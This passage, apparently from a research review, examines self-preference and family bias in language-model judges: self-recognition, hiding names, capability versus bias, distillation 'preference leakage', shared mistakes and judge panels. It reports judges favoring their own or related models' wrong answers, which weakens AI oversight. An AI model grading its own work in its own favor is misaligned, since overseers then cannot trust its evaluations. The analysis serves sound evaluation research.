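A follow-up experiment could label the same medical answers "your own answer" or "another model's answer", with half of the labels false. If the self label raised an answer's rank, real names probably did not do so because the judges failed to connect their own names with themselves. If the self label made no difference, labels may matter only when the options are nearly equal.

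### Being told is different from recognizing

The self-recognition hypothesis has two steps. The judge detects that a text is its own, and this raises the score. A label skips the first step by telling the judge whether the text is its own. The results with self and other labels therefore show that the second step can happen in all ten judges, but they are not evidence that judges detect their own text in ordinary use. In the unlabeled experiment, a classifier could often identify the pattern in each model's selections, but the judges as a group did not favor their own.

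The medical study also doesn't establish whether the judges recognize their own answers. Its researchers think the judges favor features of those answers, such as style or preferred kinds of evidence, without recognizing the answers as theirs. The data would also fit judges that recognize their answers but don't report it. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that separates the judge's belief about the author from the features of the text. Giving the judge correct names may not do this, because the text stays the same and the judge's belief may too.

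A judge can also learn who the author is from the layout of a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action more leniently when the layout presents it as their own, but that telling them they took it has little effect.

### What hiding names can fix

Hiding names prevents a judge from reacting to a label, including a false one, or to the author's reputation, and from penalizing a text because it is labeled as AI-written. It takes almost no effort and can also help when models read each other's work. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that removing identities from the answers models exchange in a debate makes the process more trustworthy, because the models have to evaluate the arguments without knowing who made them.

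Names have to be removed from everything the judge sees. Popov's judges changed their scores because of a filename, and he suggests scrambling all such metadata before the judge sees a document. A pipeline can also accidentally tell a judge that the text is its own. Asking a model to grade "your previous answer" uses the kind of wording that raised scores in the experiment with story ingredients, which asking it to grade "this answer" would avoid.

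Hiding names can't remove a preference that comes from the text. The medical judges favored their own answers by more than one place out of eight when they saw no names, and by about the same amount (1.26 places) when they ranked answers without grading criteria. A blind evaluation may therefore still be heavily biased. Rewording the answers is meant to hide the remaining clues, but it has the drawbacks already described.

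The small drop in the medical study is also a poor reason to show judges the names. If the outside judges moved toward each author's own ranking because of the author's reputation, they would agree more without being more accurate. A safer remedy is to keep the names hidden and exclude each model's verdict on its own answer from the final score.

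## Do more capable judges favor themselves more?

Hiding names doesn't remove the clues in the text, and stronger models may be better at recognizing them. If capability improves recognition, and recognition increases self-preference, replacing a judge with a better model would make the bias worse. But a stronger judge should also be better at identifying the right answer, which would reduce the bias.

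### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly tested these links separately and on different models. Greater capability seems to improve recognition, at least of a lab's style. The best models of late 2026 name the right big lab about 98% of the time, while those tested in 2025 mostly guessed. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* reports that models with higher Arena Elo scores, which are based on people's votes between chatbots, tend to recognize their own text better, partly because models identify the text they judge better as their own.

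The evidence that recognition increases preference comes mainly from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and from open-weight models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labels also raised the scores given by ten newer models, but a judge doesn't need to recognize text that is already labeled. Most studies of capability compare a model's skill directly with its bias, without measuring recognition.

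### Are strong models right to choose themselves?

Chen, Wei and colleagues compared 11 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Because the seven models were the same for every judge, it is fair to compare how often the judges chose their own answers.

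The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, the MMLU multiple-choice questions, and a set of programming problems. Models that solved more of them chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 in code. They also judged more accurately when exactly one answer was right, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90.

Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem over another model's, and only one of the two was right, its choice was correct 97% of the time. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 95%. On the other two tests, the figures for both models were between 81% and 89%.

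These percentages don't show that strong models judge well, though. A model whose answer is right in 90% of pairs could choose its own answer every time without reading either one, and 90% of its choices would be correct, giving it a judging accuracy of 90% as well. Both figures would rise with problem-solving skill even if every judge always chose its own answer. Testing the judges on pairs of other models' answers would avoid this problem.

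The harmful rate also avoids this problem, because it leaves out pairs in which the judge's own answer is right. Qwen 2.5 72B had a harmful rate of 86% in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models tended to have higher rates on both tests. The trend was weaker in code, where the large models chose their own failing programs roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

Some of the trend may come from how the researchers count verdicts. If a judge changes its choice when the answers swap places, they record a tie, which doesn't count as choosing itself. A weak judge that always picks the first answer therefore has a harmful rate of zero, and one that picks at random each time has a rate of 25%. A judge whose verdicts are perfectly steady but unrelated to which answer is right would have a rate of 50%. Steadier verdicts could explain a rise to 50%, but not to 86%.

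A strong model may also repeat its own mistakes when it judges, which would raise the harmful rate without any favoritism. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the larger Qwen models still showed a bias when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for these repeated mistakes.

### Fewer errors, but more of them in its own favor

A more capable judge can make fewer judging mistakes overall while a larger share of them favor its own answers. As it improves, it catches more errors, but mostly in other models' answers, because it already missed the errors in its own answers when it wrote them.

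The code results of Pombal and colleagues include an extreme case. The table shows how often two judges wrongly passed code that had failed a test.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Share of these mistakes that favored the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 | 252 of 17,722 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,172 of 1,962 | 7,469 of 11,959 | 14% |

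GPT-5 is by far the better judge, making 380 of these mistakes to Gemma's 8,641. But a third of GPT-5's mistakes favored its own code, which accounted for only 2% of the failures in the comparison. Gemma's code accounted for 14% of the failures, and 14% of Gemma's mistakes favored it. GPT-5's self-preference ratio is therefore 20, while Gemma's is 0.97.

The ratio is a poor guide to how much a judge would distort a leaderboard. GPT-5's wrong passes would raise its own pass rate by about 2 percentage points and an average unrelated model's by 0.4. Gemma's would raise its own by about 20 points and an average unrelated model's by about 14. Despite its neutral ratio, Gemma's judging helps Gemma more than its average rival because Gemma fails more tests and so has more failures that can be wrongly passed.

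Among the 12 judges in that study, the four most accurate on code all had ratios of at least 1.7, and only one of the other eight did. The pattern was different on the medical conversations in HealthBench, where Llama 4 Maverick was the second most accurate judge but had the lowest ratio, 0.71, though its own votes helped set the standard of accuracy.

### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

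*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tries to remove differences in quality from the comparison. Twenty models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.2 3B, answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, in steps of 0.25. The researchers averaged the two models' scores and treated two answers as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.25) and Kimi K2 Thinking (9.375) both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

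Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They also gave it equal pairs in which other models had written both answers, designated one answer as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

Bias = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing the target answer.

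A hypothetical judge chooses its own answer in both orders in 62 of 100 equal pairs. In 100 equal pairs by other models, it chooses the target in both orders 50 times, so its bias is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. A negative result would mean that the judge tends to choose other models' answers over its own.

Subtracting the baseline, as the researchers define it, corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. It doesn't remove general preferences, such as a judge's liking for the style in which it writes, though the researchers say it does. Each pair of outside answers enters the formula twice, with each answer as the target once, so a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders scores one hit out of two, whichever answer it prefers. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

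The researchers measured judging ability by giving each model 100 pairs of answers in which one had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, and counting how often the model chose the higher-scoring answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Chose the clearly better answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | +0.152 |
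| Grok 4 Fast | 85% | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (0324) | 82% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favored itself most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself.

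According to the paper's introduction, more capable models often have a larger bias, but the paper's results don't support this. It reports no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. It gives no coefficient for the relationship between judging ability and bias, but the published figures yield a correlation of about 0.17 across all 20 models and about 0.15 across the 13 that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time.

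The study is also weak evidence that no relationship exists. Those 13 models scored between 81% and 87% on 100 pairs each, and the standard error of such a score is nearly 4 points, so the test barely separates them. Some of the lower scores also look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 55% and 51%, hardly better than guessing, but the prompt told judges to reply with a single letter, which may not suit models built to reason at length.

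The two DeepSeek models are the most informative comparison. They have the same number of parameters and the same score for judging ability, but the newer one is far more biased. Something other than size or judging ability must explain the difference, perhaps a change in training. A model with almost no bias on these questions can also still be biased on others, as DeepSeek-V3 was when it overrated its own answers to Mahbub and Feng's reading questions.

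The paper suggests that reasoning may make a model overconfident, because the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B had biases between 0.34 and 0.54 on the three main types of task. But those tasks made up 86% of the questions and the model's overall bias is only 0.124, so the figures can't all be right.

### Can two models certify that answers are equal?

The two models that did the scoring gave the same answer scores that differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for equality. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.66.

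Averaging can hide these disagreements. Suppose GPT-5 scores two answers 9 and 8, and Gemini scores them 8 and 9. Both answers average 8.5, so they count as equal, although neither model rated them equal. A judge that agrees with GPT-5 could choose the first answer for its quality, whoever wrote it.

Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their judgments matched the automated scores on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time. That is respectable, because the researchers deliberately chose close cases, but the experts still disagreed with the automated label on about one pair in five.

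Random mistakes of this kind would tend to cancel out, but shared blind spots would not. If GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue something that LongCat does well, LongCat's answers will be better than their supposed equals, and LongCat's correct preference for them will look like bias. Changing the threshold can't fix this. Across thresholds from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's bias stayed between 0.27 and 0.34, and Claude's between −0.23 and −0.20.

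A better check would be to give the same pairs to the other 19 models. If they also chose LongCat's answers about 74% of the time, as LongCat did, its preference would reflect quality or common taste. If they chose them only about half the time, the case for self-preference would be much stronger.

### Judging one quality at a time

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four of the models: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2, and two sizes of Gemma 3. They told each judge to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn before choosing one. A familiar style should have less influence on a narrow question, such as which answer is more accurate, than on an overall impression.

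The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at picking clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three averaged a reduction of less than 20%.

It is unclear whether the judges compared one quality at a time. The paper describes a majority vote across the five qualities, but the published prompt calls for a final decision on overall quality, given as a single letter. The judge never writes down the five comparisons, so listing the criteria may have been enough to produce the effect. In a stricter version, the judge would record all five verdicts and a program would count them.

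### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that answered at once, reasoned briefly, or reasoned at length. On mathematics and MMLU, brief reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in every model, and long reasoning reduced it further. But the judges that reasoned at length were separate models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so they differed from the others in more than the amount of reasoning.

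Later results are less encouraging. In the study of 20 models, asking high-bias judges to explain their reasoning before judging sometimes slightly increased their bias. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval's checkable instructions. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

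Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate at high effort than at the default setting (92% versus 84%), but it was also more biased by this measure, with a ratio of 1.63 versus 0.98. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase in bias may be due to chance, but it fits the pattern of fewer errors, with a larger share of them in the judge's own favor. While reasoning, a judge may find its mistake or repeat the argument that led to it.

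### The newest judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used eight medical judges, two models from each of four developers, and labeled one model in each pair as higher-capability. In the GPT, Claude and Qwen pairs, the higher-capability model had the larger gap between its ranking of its own answers and the outside judges' ranking of them. In the Gemini pair, the higher-capability model, 3.1 Pro, had the smaller gap, at 0.68 places compared with 1.24 for 3.7 Flash. In the simulated consultations, the higher-capability model had the larger average gap in all four pairs, but the two models differed by 0.05 places or less for GPT and Gemini.

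The labels don't always match performance on the task. The eight judges together ranked Terra's answers above Sol's and Flash's above Pro's.

Across developers, the researchers found that the size of a model's gap did not track the quality of its answers. But the measure limits how large the gap can be, and the limit is tightest for the best models. Outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its gap could hardly exceed 1 place. Calculated from the study's figures, the gap was about 96% of its largest possible size for Opus, 80% or slightly more for the two GPT models, 40% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and less than 20% for the other four. Measured this way, the models with better answers mostly favor themselves more.

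That doesn't prove a stronger bias either, because the best answers should rank first more often. The outside judges also favored their own answers, which would have pushed Opus's answers down and widened the gap between its judgments and theirs.

Other tests of recent models show no consistent trend. In Anthropic's experiment, the more capable Claude models were less lenient toward transcripts labeled as Claude's work. *Section 4b*, a summary of that assessment, places Sonnet 4.6's bias between those of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reports that Mythos Preview's bias was about as small as Opus 4.6's.

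*The Quiet Bundling* reports that two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, did not rate their own company's code more favorably. Among judges that assess answers about images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a relatively strong bias in both the small Gemma 3 4B and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a weak one in GPT-4o.

### Recognition and preference in the same frontier models

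No published study appears to have measured both recognition and self-preference in the strongest closed models of 2026. Of the two, the medical study measured only self-preference, and Desai and colleagues measured only recognition. Pombal and colleagues measured both, but only in nine open-weight judges.

Comparing results across studies doesn't fill the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias in the medical study, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was much worse than Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon at naming the lab behind a text. This doesn't fit the idea that the models best at recognition are the most biased, but the studies used different models, texts and questions.

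A direct test would ask several versions of one model family, in separate prompts, which of two answers they wrote and which is better. The test would need an answer key and control answers by other models to distinguish better judgment from weaker bias. If capability increases bias through recognition, stronger versions should show more excess preference for their own wrong answers, and the increase should occur mainly for answers they can identify as their own.

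## Does a judge also favor models from its own family?

The usual precaution against self-preference is to stop a model from judging its own output. This is not enough if the judge also favors related models, such as an older version of itself or a smaller model from the same lab. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was far more lenient with failing code from OpenAI's open-weight model than with failing code from unrelated models.

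Family bias also helps test the recognition hypothesis, because the judge didn't write the text it favors. If self-recognition raises the score, the judge must be mistaking a related model's text for its own. It might instead recognize which lab's model wrote the text, which the best models of late 2026 can do very reliably for the three biggest labs.

Familiar wording and shared beliefs can bias a judge even when it doesn't recognize its own writing. Both could also lead it to favor other models in its family, since models from one lab often learn from much of the same data. If familiar wording causes the bias, rewriting the text should weaken it. If shared beliefs cause it, the judge should favor any model that makes the same mistakes, including one from another company.

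### Separating family from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated self-preference and family bias together. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and then scored all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also scored every answer. The researchers fitted a regression of this form:

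judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it).

Here a measures how generous the judge is, and β measures how closely it follows the human scores. The judge adds a bonus of γ to its own answers and λ to answers from other models in its family. Suppose a is 0, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and λ is 0.10, and people give three answers the same score of 0.5. The judge would give 0.65 to its own answer, 0.50 to the answer from another model in its family and 0.40 to the answer from an unrelated model.

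The GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their families higher than the human scores would predict, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, even though the Claude judges as a group showed family bias. The regression estimates one λ for the whole family, so it can't show how much each judge contributed to that bias.

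The effects are small in absolute terms. But most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a self-preference bonus of about 0.02 could change which of two strong models ranks first.

Errors in the human scores could produce a false bonus. If people miss some of what makes the Claude answers good, and a Claude judge notices it, the difference will appear as family bias in the regression. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis but replaced the people with judges from an unrelated family, and the GPT and Claude families still showed a substantial bias. The bias also remained when they removed the answers of the two weakest models.

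A newer experiment needs no outside measure of quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. For each family, they calculated how much support its answers received from the judge in the same family, and subtracted the average support from the other three judges. The answers are the same in both cases, so their quality cancels out. (A verdict that changed with the order counted as half a win for each side.)

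| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference in points | Judge's choices that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 53.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 47.3% |

Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias toward their own families once answer quality is controlled for. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

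However, the judges also differ in skill, and this doesn't cancel out. A judge that chooses only by position gives every family 50% when both orders are counted. Yi's judge gave its own family 49.7%, so it may have failed to detect that Yi's answers were weaker. Its choices changed with the order about as often as they would if it ignored the content and picked the first answer 63% of the time. Qwen's judge was the most consistent of the four, so even without bias it should have given the best answers more support than the other judges did. Gemma's judge shows the clearest favoritism. It was so inconsistent that its support should have been close to 50%, but it gave 54.3% to its own family's answers, which the other judges rated below average.

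How predictable an answer is to the judge statistically explains much of the preference for its own family. Text from the judge's own family was more predictable, with average log-probabilities corresponding to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. After controlling for quality, length and style, an answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. When Awuni and colleagues also controlled for predictability, the figure fell to about 12%. They caution that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, since something else could make text from the same family both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

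Recent closed models show smaller or less consistent effects. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly models' answers show various personality traits. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the Claude models' trait scores rose by 0.016 on average and the Gemini models' fell by 0.025, relative to the GPT models. However, a higher trait score doesn't necessarily mean the judge considered the answers better.

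In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On one measure, each judge scored explanations produced with its own model 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. On the other measure, GPT-5.4 gave lower scores than Gemini to nearly every model's explanations, including its own. The two judges ranked the models almost identically.

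### Judging one's own students

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model, can also make a model related to its judge, because developers often use the teacher to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the teacher favors its student.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used the base versions of both models, which had not yet been trained to imitate another chatbot. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the newly trained models in pairs.

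The score measures the percentage by which the win rate each teacher gives its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than the 50% average. If Gemini favors its own student by the same percentage, the score for the pair is 20%.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, respectively. The bias therefore appeared only in pairs that included Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama judge so similarly that each rates the other's student about as highly as its own. If so, the score would miss a preference that both judges share.

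For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was the judge's student, using the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Writer was the judge's student, using new instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
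| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second and third rows involve a student's student, which learned from no text written by the judge, but the bias was nearly as strong as before. Being trained on the judge's output, even indirectly, mattered more than coming from the same company. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and two judges that guess would score zero.

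Students that learned only from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers showed much less bias (5.2%) than those that copied its answers. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no bias in the teachers' favor (−2.7%). In mixed training data, the bias rose with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

Style accounts for part of this. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% after it removed their formatting. The score for the Llama and Gemini pair fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6% without style and 14.5% without formatting.

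### Can a judge recognize its relatives?

Li and colleagues also asked the three teachers to identify their students' answers, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time when it saw one text and 52.0% when it saw a pair. On the same two tests, Gemini scored 53.2% and 44.2%, and Llama scored 41.8% and 29.8%. A small classifier trained on examples told the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clues to their origin.

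This is fairly strong evidence that a judge can favor a related model without being able to identify it as related. GPT-4o and Gemini strongly favored their students but had no useful ability to pick them out. Llama's 29.8% is too far below 50% to be ordinary guessing, though, so its answers may have depended on some misleading feature of the text. As with self-recognition, a judge may also respond to clues that don't show up in its answer to a direct question.

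The researchers contrast this with self-preference, which they regard as easier for a judge to detect. Later results weaken the contrast, because the ten models Bai and colleagues tested mostly failed to recognize their own text too.

In a small study from November 2026, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to judge the same stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a family with the author did not help a judge recognize the author's character, though the judge might still recognize the family itself.

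No experiment has tested whether recognizing a lab's style makes the newest models favor that lab's writing. An experiment could test this using the models' mistakes about who wrote a text. Claude models attribute most of the writing of Kimi K3, a rival company's model, to Claude. If recognizing the lab causes the bias, a Claude judge should favor K3 texts it attributes to Anthropic over equally good and familiar K3 texts it attributes to someone else.

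### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can be alike in what they get wrong, even if they have no known connection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA. It compares how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy:

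CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%. They will pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, which adds 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

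The researchers then had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions in their own words. Nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation exists because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

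In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

A judge that only answered each question itself and checked for a match would produce a strong correlation of this kind, without recognizing the source or preferring a familiar style. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shared mistakes than about stylistic preference, and it is weaker evidence about judging essays or stories, where there is no single answer to agree on.

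Goel and colleagues conclude that, in either case, models that resemble the judge have an advantage on leaderboards. Excluding the judge's own model from the rankings, as is often done to make them fair, does not remove this advantage.

### Committees of judges

The best-known remedy is to combine judges from several families. *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed this in 2024, using a panel of three fairly small models: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model judged an answer separately, and a majority vote or an average of their scores decided the result. The panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4.

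The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of factual questions in the main test. On Natural Questions, for example, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4. But Haiku alone scored 0.749, and it beat the panel on one of the other sets. GPT-4 also improved to 0.725 with an instruction not to overthink. So combining several judges added only a little on these questions, and most of the gain came from avoiding a poor one.

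The evidence on bias is more favorable to panels. On a set of harder questions, the gap between the judge's marks and people's marks varied less across models when the panel was the judge (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than when GPT-3.5 was (6.1 points). On a set of difficult chatbot prompts, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people ranked it fourth. Overall, the panel's ranking of the models was closer to the human ranking than GPT-4's was.

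Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces family bias but doesn't remove it. If each of three judges adds 6 points to its relatives' scores, a model with one relative on the panel gains 2 points on average, while a model with none gains nothing. In pairwise comparisons, the organizers can avoid this by leaving out any judge related to either model, since the remaining judges still see both answers. When answers are rated individually, leaving out related judges would mean using different judges for different models, so the organizers would need to adjust the scores for how strict each judge is.

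The choice of panel can change many results. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed between a balanced panel of four families and a panel in which one judge was related to one of the candidates. Favoritism doesn't explain all of these differences. Gemma alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because it tended to pick whichever answer came first.

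Judges from different families also make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labeled. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), an average correlation ρ of 0.44 reduces nine votes to the equivalent of two. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

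That limits accuracy more than fairness. A panel whose members share blind spots can still prevent one lab's judge from deciding the result, but it can't correct a preference that all its members share. The mixed committee that Pombal and colleagues tested was still several times as lenient with GPT-5's failing code as with other models'.

A second judge from another family seems to help more than one from the same family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B judged answers with misleading cues in its prompt, such as a citation of a false authority. Adding a second Qwen judge raised accuracy on the authority test from 66.5% to 74.0%, but GPT-4o was a better second judge on three of the four kinds of cue. This may just be because GPT-4o is a better judge, and the best outside model depended on the cue.

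Where some human ratings are available, researchers can measure a judge's bias and correct for it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bonuses from the judge's scores. Li and colleagues tried several ways to reduce GPT-4's bias toward models trained on GPT output. They measured the bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favored those models minus the rate at which it wrongly disfavored them. Calibrating GPT-4's scores on a separate set of examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Asking it to reason first reduced the bias only to 15.6 points, and paraphrasing the answers or warning it about the bias slightly increased it.

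### Which judges count as outsiders?

Judge panels and exclusion rules usually group models into families by company. Distillation makes this grouping unreliable, because a model that learned from a rival's output can be closer to the rival than to some older models from its own lab. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Mistral students trained on GPT-4o's answers were relatives of GPT-4o as far as bias was concerned. If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude's output, as Anthropic alleges, a panel of Claude and Kimi judges is less diverse than the two company names suggest.

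Few developers disclose all their training data, so evaluators often can't trace these connections. They can instead measure similarity directly. CAPA needs only the two models' answers to a set of questions. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each candidate's text is to each judge, which requires token probabilities that not all companies provide. Neither method guarantees that a dissimilar judge will be available. Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, even across companies.
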